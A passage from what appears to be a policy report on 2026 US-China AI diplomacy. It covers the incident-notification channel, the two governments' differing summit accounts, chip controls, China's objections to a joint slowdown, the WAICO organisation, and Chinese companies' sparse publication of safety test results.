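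On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two officials did not discuss American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to a Reuters report cited in *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Infostart. The controls had dominated the meeting in Geneva.

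Later that week in Washington, Trump and Xi approved an AI dialogue and an incident channel. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, and Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. In early December it was still unclear whether the AI dialogue round planned for 27 November had taken place. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to Reuters, the unresolved issues there include tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce.

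### Where the two governments' accounts differ

After the Washington summit, the two governments published similar lists of results, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and the White House in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) largely reprints the American list. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting. The main American source is Bessent's CNBC interview, quoted in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

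| | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Term for the technology | AI; no agreement on a new term | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" |
| Date of the next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents | Yes, for "AI incidents" | Yes, for "SI incidents" |
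| Military decisions (November) | Not mentioned | Humans should always be involved |

The difference in terms could matter if the two governments disagree about whether to use the channel. If a fairly simple AI program shut down a hospital, that would clearly be an AI incident, but an American official could say it had nothing to do with superintelligence. Neither government has publicly defined "incident". The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

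The disagreement over Shenzhen is more serious, because only the United States has described the military understanding. It appears in no written statement from the meeting, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the American state broadcaster VOA. Bessent also described it in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The narrower version might let a machine order a small strike. China's silence does not show that Xi refused, since Beijing says little about its armed forces. But without a shared text, neither government can hold the other to the understanding.

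Trump's statements on AI regulation varied. According to Mint, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulation. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two leaders' approaches as opposites.

### Containment and the chip rule

Mistrust is the biggest obstacle on the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs. Many Chinese analysts reason that the United States is unlikely to want shared limits for the sake of mutual safety when it calls China its strategic rival, treats the competition as zero-sum and keeps tightening its chip restrictions. Some also think the United States has historically sought negotiated guardrails when its technological lead was small and relied on pressure when it was large. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese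 "naturally" regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies had been able to use chips that never entered China by renting computing power in overseas data centres. The rule also increased scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so in the same month his department was responsible for both cooperating with China on AI safety and restricting its access to computing power.

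The same day, a journalist asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. Mao replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, China News Service reported.

The containment argument is less convincing as an explanation of the talks themselves. The United States can restrict chip exports without China's consent, so it has little need to disguise containment as a safety dialogue. Nothing the two governments have announced since May 2026 limits a Chinese model. To hold China back through a shared slowdown, the United States would also have to offer to slow down, which Trump has ruled out.

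China's shortage of computing power is also partly its own choice. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip one tier below its best. But in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explained that Beijing had delayed purchases while officials debated whether buying the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology. Chinese AI companies want the chips, but security officials accept them only as a stopgap. In November, Bessent said China had placed few orders.

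If Beijing hesitates to accept H200s, offering it chips is less likely to secure its cooperation on safety. Beijing would place much value only on better chips or the machines that make them, which Washington is even less willing to sell.

The November rule did not stop the diplomacy either. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet Xi hugged Trump at the airport and repeated his call to cooperate on AI. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that Beijing attributed the latest curbs to divisions within the administration and so wanted to stay close to the president. Export controls derailed a meeting about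 AI in 2024, but two years later they seem to limit what China will promise more than whether it will talk.

### Why China will not slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development for safety reasons. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger for the US and the world". Chinese readers could easily take this as a proposal to pause while the United States was ahead.

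Chinese officials have tended to avoid the question of a slowdown, as spokesperson Guo Jiakun did three days later. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up.

A joint pause would look one-sided from Beijing because, although it would treat both countries equally, it would preserve the lead of whichever was ahead. Suppose that American companies are six months ahead and that both countries stop training more capable models for a year. When they start again, the Americans are still six months ahead. If only the American companies had stopped, Chinese companies would have caught up halfway through the year.

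Export controls make a one-year joint pause worse for China. During the pause, American companies could keep adding advanced chips to their data centres, while the controls limited what Chinese companies could add. American companies might then restart with a bigger advantage.

Unlike a pause, a ceiling on capability would let Chinese companies keep improving until they reached the agreed level, and the American lead would disappear. A ceiling should therefore be easier than a pause for Beijing to accept, and harder for Washington. The example assumes that AI progress is steady and that both governments can measure it, which is not really true. But it suggests that China objects partly to the form a slowdown would take.

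China has also not had to respond to an official American offer. American executives, researchers and some members of Congress have called for a slowdown, but their president opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. China therefore loses nothing by refusing at present, so its refusal is weak evidence of what Xi would do if an American president offered a joint limit that both sides could check, along with looser export controls.

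### Inspections, lasting promises and the "G2"

Checking such a limit would raise another Chinese objection. Verifying what is inside a frontier model can require access to its training data, weights and code. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations could be used to gather intelligence on China's leading AI companies and on sensitive industrial or government data. These experts would probably reject any inspection of a model's internals. Tests that examine only a model's responses to inputs avoid this problem, but they make promises harder to verify.

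The objection to foreign inspection is reasonable, and American companies would surely be just as unwilling to let Chinese inspectors examine their unreleased models. It is much weaker for open-weight models, which foreigners can test without Beijing's permission. It also does not rule out comparing test methods. Matt Sheehan warned on ChinaTalk that learning how to test for a dangerous ability can help a laboratory build it, but he thought the two countries could share fairly high-level information. Bessent says he wants to exchange good practice for testing models before release, which should not require either country to hand over a model.

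China also doubts that American promises will last. Geopolitechs reports a fear that Congress or a later president could undo an agreement, and that Americans might then use China's concessions to accuse it of failing to comply. The Trump administration let its predecessor's dialogue lapse, which supports the first part of this fear. American policy may change again. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were signalling a push for stricter chip controls once the new Congress sits in January.

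Both American and Chinese promises have lapsed, including China's 2015 commitment on commercial cyber theft. Durability also matters more for some commitments than for others. If Washington stopped answering an AI hotline, China would be no worse off than before it had one, whereas a company that gave up a year of training could not get the year back. If Beijing mainly feared American backsliding, it would have reason to put agreements in writing, yet it left the military understanding out of its own account.

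China's last objection concerns its standing with developing countries. Beijing presents itself as their representative, and some analysts told Geopolitechs that moving quickly towards a two-power arrangement, or "G2", could undermine that role. The journalist who asked Guo about the new dialogue on 28 September suggested that the dialogue was closer to the American model and might mark a shift in China's position. Guo pointed to the UN but also called talks with Washington an important pathway to "AI for good", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

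Of China's four objections, this one seems to have restricted the country least. In the same year, China founded its own AI organisation with other countries and opened a dialogue with the United States. China's desire for status can even favour bilateral talks because, as Gewirtz said, other countries look to the two strongest powers for leadership. The objection would matter more if the two governments tried to write rules for everyone else.

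### What Americans suspect

American officials worry that Chinese companies are taking American technology. In a spring 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of running "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

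If the accusation of copying is true, American companies pay for much of the progress their competitors use, and closer contact could let those competitors copy more. But the alleged copying mostly happened while official AI talks were suspended, so refusing to talk evidently did not prevent it.

Washington also worries that criminals and terrorists will use open Chinese models for hacking. Bessent says attackers already use "dangerous" Chinese models. This gives Washington a reason to want Chinese cooperation, since export controls can delay such models but can't undo their release.

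Americans also suspect that China treats AI safety as something to trade for chips. The Geneva talks are the best evidence. After the May summit, the American think tank CSIS judged in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing was trying to gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls.

In September, however, the two sides reportedly left chip controls out of their talks, although the talks were part of trade negotiations and China could easily have raised the subject. One reason may be that China has better leverage than an AI hotline. It can restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals that American factories need, and the White House was still complaining about shortages after the Washington summit.

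The hardest American concern to answer is that nobody can check many of China's promises. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Keeping a human involved takes time, so a military that wants speed has a reason to make that involvement a formality. An outside observer can hardly tell an officer who weighs a machine's recommendations from one who approves them all. American forces have the same incentive, and China cannot inspect them either. Liao supports the military understanding but wants the two governments to define which decisions humans must make.

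The incident channel would also depend on honest reporting. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Earlier hotlines have a patchy record. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in what Washington called an accident.

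A channel between the two governments can be useful even if they distrust each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires only that they recognise their shared vulnerabilities. If one government mistook the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack, as Xiao Qian fears, the other could use the channel to explain what had happened. The first government might not believe the explanation, but it would have more information than if it had heard nothing.

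### Did China move, or did the United States?

The clearest change in 2026 was in Washington, where an administration that had dismissed AI safety put it on the agenda in April and proposed the notification system in September. The Los Angeles Times described the new interest in talks as a surprise reversal and attributed it to shared alarm over Mythos.

Geopolitechs suggests further motives for Washington. Reviewing the most powerful American models before release would slow American companies down, so Washington has a reason to want China to do the same. It may also want China to keep such models from criminals and terrorists, and to accept limits on their military use. The first motive partly supports China's suspicion because it concerns the pace of the AI race, though asking China for equal restraint is different from trying to hold back only China.

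China's position also appears to have shifted. Its delegation in Geneva treated runaway AI as an academic matter, but in Shenzhen Xi himself asked Trump to help keep AI under human control. China now sends a vice premier to the talks. Lee also thinks Beijing came to see a danger in American companies building powerful hacking tools that China could not obtain, while Chinese networks remained exposed.

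But some of this is less new than it seems. Xi had already appeared to favour an emergency channel in 2023. China can raise chip controls in the trade negotiations that surround the AI dialogue, so it may have lost nothing by leaving them out of one meeting. Foreign Minister Wang Yi also repeated an old complaint on 13 November. He called for more dialogue on AI and opposed turning technology into a security issue, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

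On balance, the United States changed its position more than China did, and that change explains why talks resumed when they did. China would probably have accepted a dialogue in 2025 if Washington had wanted one, because it had already agreed to one with Biden and talking required it to give up little. China's leaders now seem to take AI safety more seriously, but there is little sign yet that they will give up more for it.

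In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China could warn each other directly about serious incidents, but should have no illusions about their differences and would go on competing, the Hong Kong news service etnet reported. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, neither country has much reason to accept a limit that might lock in or erase the American lead, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

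It is harder to say what will happen if the gap narrows further. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks. If so, further Chinese progress could make Washington less willing to talk. Geopolitechs argues instead that Washington felt a new urgency to talk because China was only months behind. Events in 2026 fit that argument better, since the United States proposed the notification system two months after Kimi K3 had raised fears that the American lead was gone. But it tightened its chip controls that same autumn, so Chinese progress may make Washington more eager both to talk and to hold China back.

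## How does China frame AI risk, and what does the framing achieve?

Beijing and Washington want different things from AI, and they also describe it differently. A frame is a way of describing a problem that makes some solutions seem natural and others unreasonable. Chinese diplomats mainly use five frames: that development and safety belong together, that the AI divide is unjust, that all countries have equal rights under the UN, that some governments stretch national security too far, and that humans must stay in control.

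### What each frame commits China to

In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Official Chinese statements often balance *anquan* (safety or security) against development, as DigiChina explained in its account of China's safety institute. The pairing reassures Chinese companies that regulation will not stop their work, and developing countries that safety rules need not shut them out. It commits China to some regulation at home, but China does not have to say which goal takes priority when the two conflict. A government that ranked safety first would find it harder to dismiss calls for a slowdown.

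Xi also warned against "new historical injustice in AI" and promised to help poorer countries catch up. Johanna Costigan pointed out in DigiChina's forum that policymakers in Washington tend to dismiss such language but are not its audience. Most countries have no frontier laboratory, and an offer of protection from exclusion matters more to them. She also thought that China's claim to be a developing country itself was becoming less convincing. Framing AI risk as exclusion has produced China's most concrete promises, though China decides how much to give. Because the remedy for exclusion is more AI, this frame doesn't require China to limit its own models.

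The appeal to equal rights has a similar audience. China's 2025 action plan described AI as an "international public good", according to Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). China also co-chairs, with Zambia, a UN "group of friends" on capacity-building that includes eighty countries and UN entities. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, which favours a country with many friends among poorer states, and the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding. China can therefore insist that the UN play the central role without accepting any limit it has not chosen.

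China directs its complaints about "overstretching" national security at Washington and at governments that Washington asks to join its export controls. Chinese experts have built a safety argument around the complaint. Fu Ying (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, sorted China's safety concerns into problems with today's applications, future risks, and geopolitical interference. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against one another, the machines were more likely to gain the upper hand.

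*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) makes a related case. It was written for the World Internet Conference, a forum that China hosts, and criticises export controls as part of a zero-sum mindset that makes governments less able and less willing to respond to AI risks together. One of the project's two leaders works at Cambridge, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions.

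Some of this argument is sound, since rivals who fear each other share fewer warnings. But it presents the removal of American chip controls as a safety measure, without any Chinese commitment in return. According to Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues, Chinese laboratory staff made a more practical version of the argument to Graylin in Shanghai, saying that laboratories short of computing power would cut corners on testing. That may be true, but a laboratory that gained more chips could also use them all for training.

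Human control has the widest appeal, because almost nobody opposes it. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) interprets the phrase as control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator. If a chatbot criticised the Party while following its operator's instructions perfectly, a safety researcher would consider it under control, but a Chinese censor would not.

Chatham House's interpretation fits much of China's domestic regulation, but it is too narrow for Xi's speech, in which he also mentioned *shikong* (loss of control). In either sense, the phrase commits China to ensuring that someone can stop an AI system, but it does not specify who that would be or how others could verify it.

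### WAICO: from guidelines to capacity-building

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat, Geopolitechs reported. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* in Outlook Business.

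A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that should steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that 38 had signed by November and that China was the first to ratify. The agreement took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk.

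SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's first 37 members. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. The larger members include Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Vietnam. A Chinese science exchange centre estimated that the members cover nearly half the world's territory and population, though China and Russia account for a good part of both.

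No G7 or EU country had joined by October, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. India was not on SESEC's list either. Thailand was not one of the 37, although its prime minister attended Xi's speech (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). China has invited the European Commission to join, according to Zerkalo, which cited a Brussels news outlet.

WAICO's Council takes decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC lists three priorities: building capacity through training, joint research and technology cooperation; matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, including through open-source projects; and supporting the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities,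 also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions.

WAICO's aims include a general commitment to reduce risks and promote trustworthy AI, but safety is not one of its three priorities. Neither SESEC nor the Chinese foreign ministry mentions testing models, reporting incidents or preventing loss of control. Capacity-building has replaced the guidelines that Ma put first in 2025. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran proposed a department for AI ethics at WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing. The proposal suggests that China had not planned one.

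Iranian officials also used the meeting to condemn the American and Israeli use of AI in war. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) Launched* (2026), an Indian exam-preparation digest from Vision IAS, says that WAICO deals only with civilian AI. If that is right, military AI is outside the organisation's remit.

WAICO's funding is unclear. SESEC's summary of the agreement includes no budget or scale of contributions. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would run the new body's operations for now, so China will probably pay most of the early costs. That would make membership cheap and give China strong influence over the choice of projects.

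### The offers and their reach

China is making its main offers under its own name, alongside WAICO. Xi promised 5,000 training and seminar places over five years, a modest number. Spread evenly over 130 developing countries, they would give each country fewer than eight a year. China has also promised AI application centres with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO, a Eurasian security bloc) and BRICS. It already runs a BRICS centre in Shanghai, opened in January 2025, and has a joint centre with Laos. The weather-warning system, MAZU, may be the most useful offer, since it is finished and meets an obvious need.

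Kendra Schaefer considered WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to draw developing countries towards China's "AI stack" of chips, models and software. In DigiChina's forum, she said Xi was betting that a Shanghai-based alternative would attract these countries because they cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules written in institutions they did not build. She called the offer more attractive than most, but noted that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not been very successful. She would believe that WAICO had real traction only when a broader range of countries joined.

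The nine countries that have signed since then do little to meet her test. Vietnam, which has its own disputes with China, is a notable addition, and so is Georgia. But Iran and Sudan have few other partners, and no rich democracy has joined. An observer from a rich democracy would be better evidence of reach than a dozen more signatures from governments that already buy Chinese equipment.

WAICO's relationship with the UN is also unsettled. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, called WAICO a push to shape governance outside the UN system. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres has also proposed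 a UN fund for AI skills, data and affordable computing power, which would do much the same work as WAICO.

Graylin thinks that China intends WAICO as a rival institution that can set standards before the UN produces anything binding, but that WAICO's programme complements the UN's. That seems right for now, but it would no longer be if members began adopting WAICO's technical standards instead of those they negotiate elsewhere.

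### The precedent of internet governance

China has tried before to change how the world governs a technology. From the 1990s, American diplomats promoted an internet where information flows freely and governance is "multi-stakeholder", meaning that companies, engineers and campaigners have a say as well as governments. Chinese leaders distrusted this model but could not stop it, so they censored the internet at home and argued abroad for cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state decides what is allowed on its own networks.

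In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN Secretary-General a draft code of conduct for information security. Under the code, states would cooperate to curb information that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability. The four countries submitted a revised version with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan in 2015. The General Assembly adopted neither version.

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Basu (2026) argues that China's influence over the internet came mainly from selling equipment. Chinese companies exported 5G networks and facial recognition systems, often more cheaply than Western competitors. Iran, Russia, India and Indonesia have all adopted internet shutdowns, content blocking or surveillance, which China also uses, but they have not signed up to China's doctrine. Basu attributes the spread of these controls mostly to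 each country's own politics.

According to Basu, Beijing now combines AI exports with a serious effort to shape the rules for AI. Basu expects it to use WAICO to agree positions among friendly states and then take them to the UN. But experience with cyber issues suggests that developing countries will not adopt the Chinese vision in full. They use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars, but they also see value in human rights safeguards and want to keep working with Europe and the United States.

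Basu wrote two months before WAICO's founding, and the study's observation that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions is now out of date. Its broader conclusion has held up better, because joining an organisation that promises to respect sovereignty and has no known power over its members is very different from accepting Chinese views on what AI may say. Even some of China's partners avoid aligning closely with it. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces an SCO declaration on AI, with its usual language about diverse civilisations and common development. The declaration lists nine member states but omits India, which is also a member.

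China may have a better chance than the precedent suggests, because it faces less organised opposition over AI than it did over the internet. Washington spent years defending its vision of the internet but has since cut its cyber diplomacy. In early 2026 it left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes digital rights, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps poorer countries with cybersecurity.

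### The American vocabulary

Trump administration officials speak mostly about winning the AI race. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that winning was the American priority, and he treated safety concerns as a hindrance. A year later in New Delhi, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said he wanted the world to use "the American AI stack". Basu found that the diplomatic part of the administration's AI Action Plan was limited to countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

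| Subject | Chinese officials | Trump administration | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Shared development | Winning a race | Each side suspects the other's proposals |
| Rules | UN at the centre, each state free to choose its own model | No global regulation | Unfavourable to a treaty, but leaves room for bilateral talks |
| Name of the technology | AI | "Super intelligence" | Unclear which systems a promise covers |
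| Control | Humans always in control | Humans involved in military decisions | Easy to endorse, hard to verify |
| Poorer countries | Training and open models | Customers for American technology | Competition for the same markets |

Talk of a race does the most harm because it feeds Beijing's suspicion of containment and makes the complaint about overstretching national security seem justified. Washington's response to WAICO also relies partly on blocs. The United States leads Pax Silica, a grouping on AI supply chains launched in late 2025 that includes Japan, Britain, Australia and India. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group called WAICO China's answer to Pax Silica, according to *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026).

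Kristy Loke, who contributed to Graylin and colleagues' report, argues that Beijing's emphasis on openness implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. If Chinese leaders fully believed that such a lead isn't decisive, they would lose little by agreeing to a joint pause that preserved a short American lead. Their reluctance to agree to one suggests that they care about the race more than they say.

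Chinese laboratories tend to define artificial general intelligence as a system "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several, Graylin found. To them, Americans who talk about superintelligence may seem to be discussing a remote fantasy or announcing a bid for supremacy. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, China's foreign ministry recorded Trump's call for cooperation on "super intelligence" without adopting the term, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

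The American and Chinese framings are more compatible on sovereignty. Trump rejects global regulation, and China insists that each state may choose its own way of governing AI. Both positions are consistent with September's incident channel, which leaves each government to regulate its own companies. Vague terms also make agreement easier. Both governments can endorse human control because neither has had to define it, but they may discover during an incident that they meant different things.

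### Influence, exports and real needs

Several Western analysts think the way China frames AI risk mainly serves to increase its influence and exports. Chatham House argues that cheap, capable open models make Beijing's diplomacy more effective, and that the models' popularity in turn supports China's bid to write the rules for AI. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times. A Chinese official also told Chatham House privately of plans to expand WAICO greatly, mostly in the Global South.

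The commercial motive is plausible. Chinese companies earn little at home from text models and chatbots, and Graylin reports that foreign demand has become their main source of growth. A training programme that teaches officials to use Chinese models also creates customers. It could bring political influence too. Basu warns that a Chinese model might censor discussion of the right to protest wherever it runs. Open weights reduce this risk because users can modify the model, but a ministry with few engineers may use it unmodified.

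Poorer countries recognized their lack of AI independently of China. Over 1,500 submissions reached the UN ahead of its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Governments put capacity-building at the top of their lists, whereas safety was the main concern of most other contributors. Guterres, who has no commercial interest in AI models, said that a handful of countries or companies could not be left to govern the technology. Ethiopia's innovation ministry presented the country's membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as part of its commitment to AI and to wider technology partnerships (Addamah, 2026, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*). Iran asked WAICO for affordable computing power and models.

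Both views can be correct. A weather-warning system can save lives in a poor country and also leave its government dependent on Chinese software. Whether members gain more than they give up depends on details WAICO has not settled, such as whether its training covers non-Chinese models and whether its standards favour Chinese suppliers. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will be pluralist in practice or spread Chinese standards. Costigan doubts that China would put cultural diversity above its own politics. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the language model that Taiwan is building from its own government data and minority languages.

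A government that receives a powerful open model without the means to test it gains a safety risk along with a capability, whether the model was shared out of generosity or self-interest.

### Does the framing change decisions?

Outsiders cannot see how Chinese leaders choose between options, so there is little direct evidence of whether framing influences their decisions. In most cases that can be checked, China seems to have started from its interests and then chosen its language. It praised the UN as the main channel for AI governance but still founded its own organisation when that suited it. It condemns technology restrictions, yet the Financial Times reported that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models.

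The possible restriction on models is the best available test of China's openness frame. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models. Graylin suggested that they had not yet heard about the restriction, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restriction was narrow. Schaefer took Xi's renewed support for open source in July as a sign that China was not ready to give it up. If Beijing does keep its best models at home, it will have shown that it supported openness only while it served China's interests.

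The way officials describe AI risk has some effect inside China. Samm Sacks, who attended the Shanghai conference, described officials' careful wording there as guidance that companies interpret and may benefit from following. Researchers can cite a phrase such as "loss of control" in a speech by Xi to justify a request for funding, and regulators can cite it to justify writing a standard, but the phrase does not determine how much support either will get.

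The framing has most clearly affected what other countries expect. By presenting the AI divide as an injustice, China attracted members who want computing power, models and training. Providing these has become WAICO's first task, ahead of the guidelines that Ma once promised, which makes it harder for China to turn WAICO into a safety body if it ever wants to. If Beijing restricts foreign access to its best models, governments that joined hoping to get them can also object that China is overstretching the concept of national security.

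## Does Chinese practice match the diplomacy?

If China kept its best open models at home, Chinese companies would lose customers and China's partners abroad would be disappointed. Accepting those losses would be better evidence of Beijing's motives than another speech about human control of AI, which requires no sacrifice.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much more an observer can learn from a costly restriction than from a diplomatic statement. Imagine that a government that truly fears AI would call for human control 95% of the time, and one that only wants to look responsible would do so 90% of the time. An observer who initially thinks the two are equally likely should be only about 51% confident that the government is afraid after hearing such a call. If the fearful government would impose a costly restriction on its own companies 40% of the time, and the other government only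 10%, seeing the restriction should instead raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 80%. Seeing no restriction should lower it only to 40%, because even a fearful government often hesitates to hurt its industry.

### What companies test and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes these commitments, which the companies signed under a state-backed industry alliance. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025.

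Few Chinese companies have published safety test results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The figure probably overstates the problem, since it counts every release equally, including models too old or weak to be dangerous. Companies may also test in private. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication without disclosing the results.

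At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The Chinese signatories were MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad. When Zhang and colleagues wrote, eight of the 20 companies had broken the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

Part of the gap may come from different ideas of what a safety test is for. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents in their original languages, labelling passages by the risk or policy discussed and judging how far the two countries agreed. It found moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. American laboratories stated clearly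 that they needed to test for such capabilities. Chinese companies knew about these tests (Tencent cited American examples in a white paper) but had not adopted them systematically.

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, included hazardous chemicals in its safety benchmark, but listed them under "content security" alongside gambling and pornography. A content test checks whether a model refuses to discuss a forbidden substance. The American documents focused more on whether a model would help someone build a weapon more than an internet search would. A model that has learned to refuse could do well on the content test and still give a lot of help to someone who gets past the refusal.

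The comparison is dated. Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, and many of the American passages came from an executive order by President Biden that the Trump administration has since rescinded. Only three of the documents came from American companies.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

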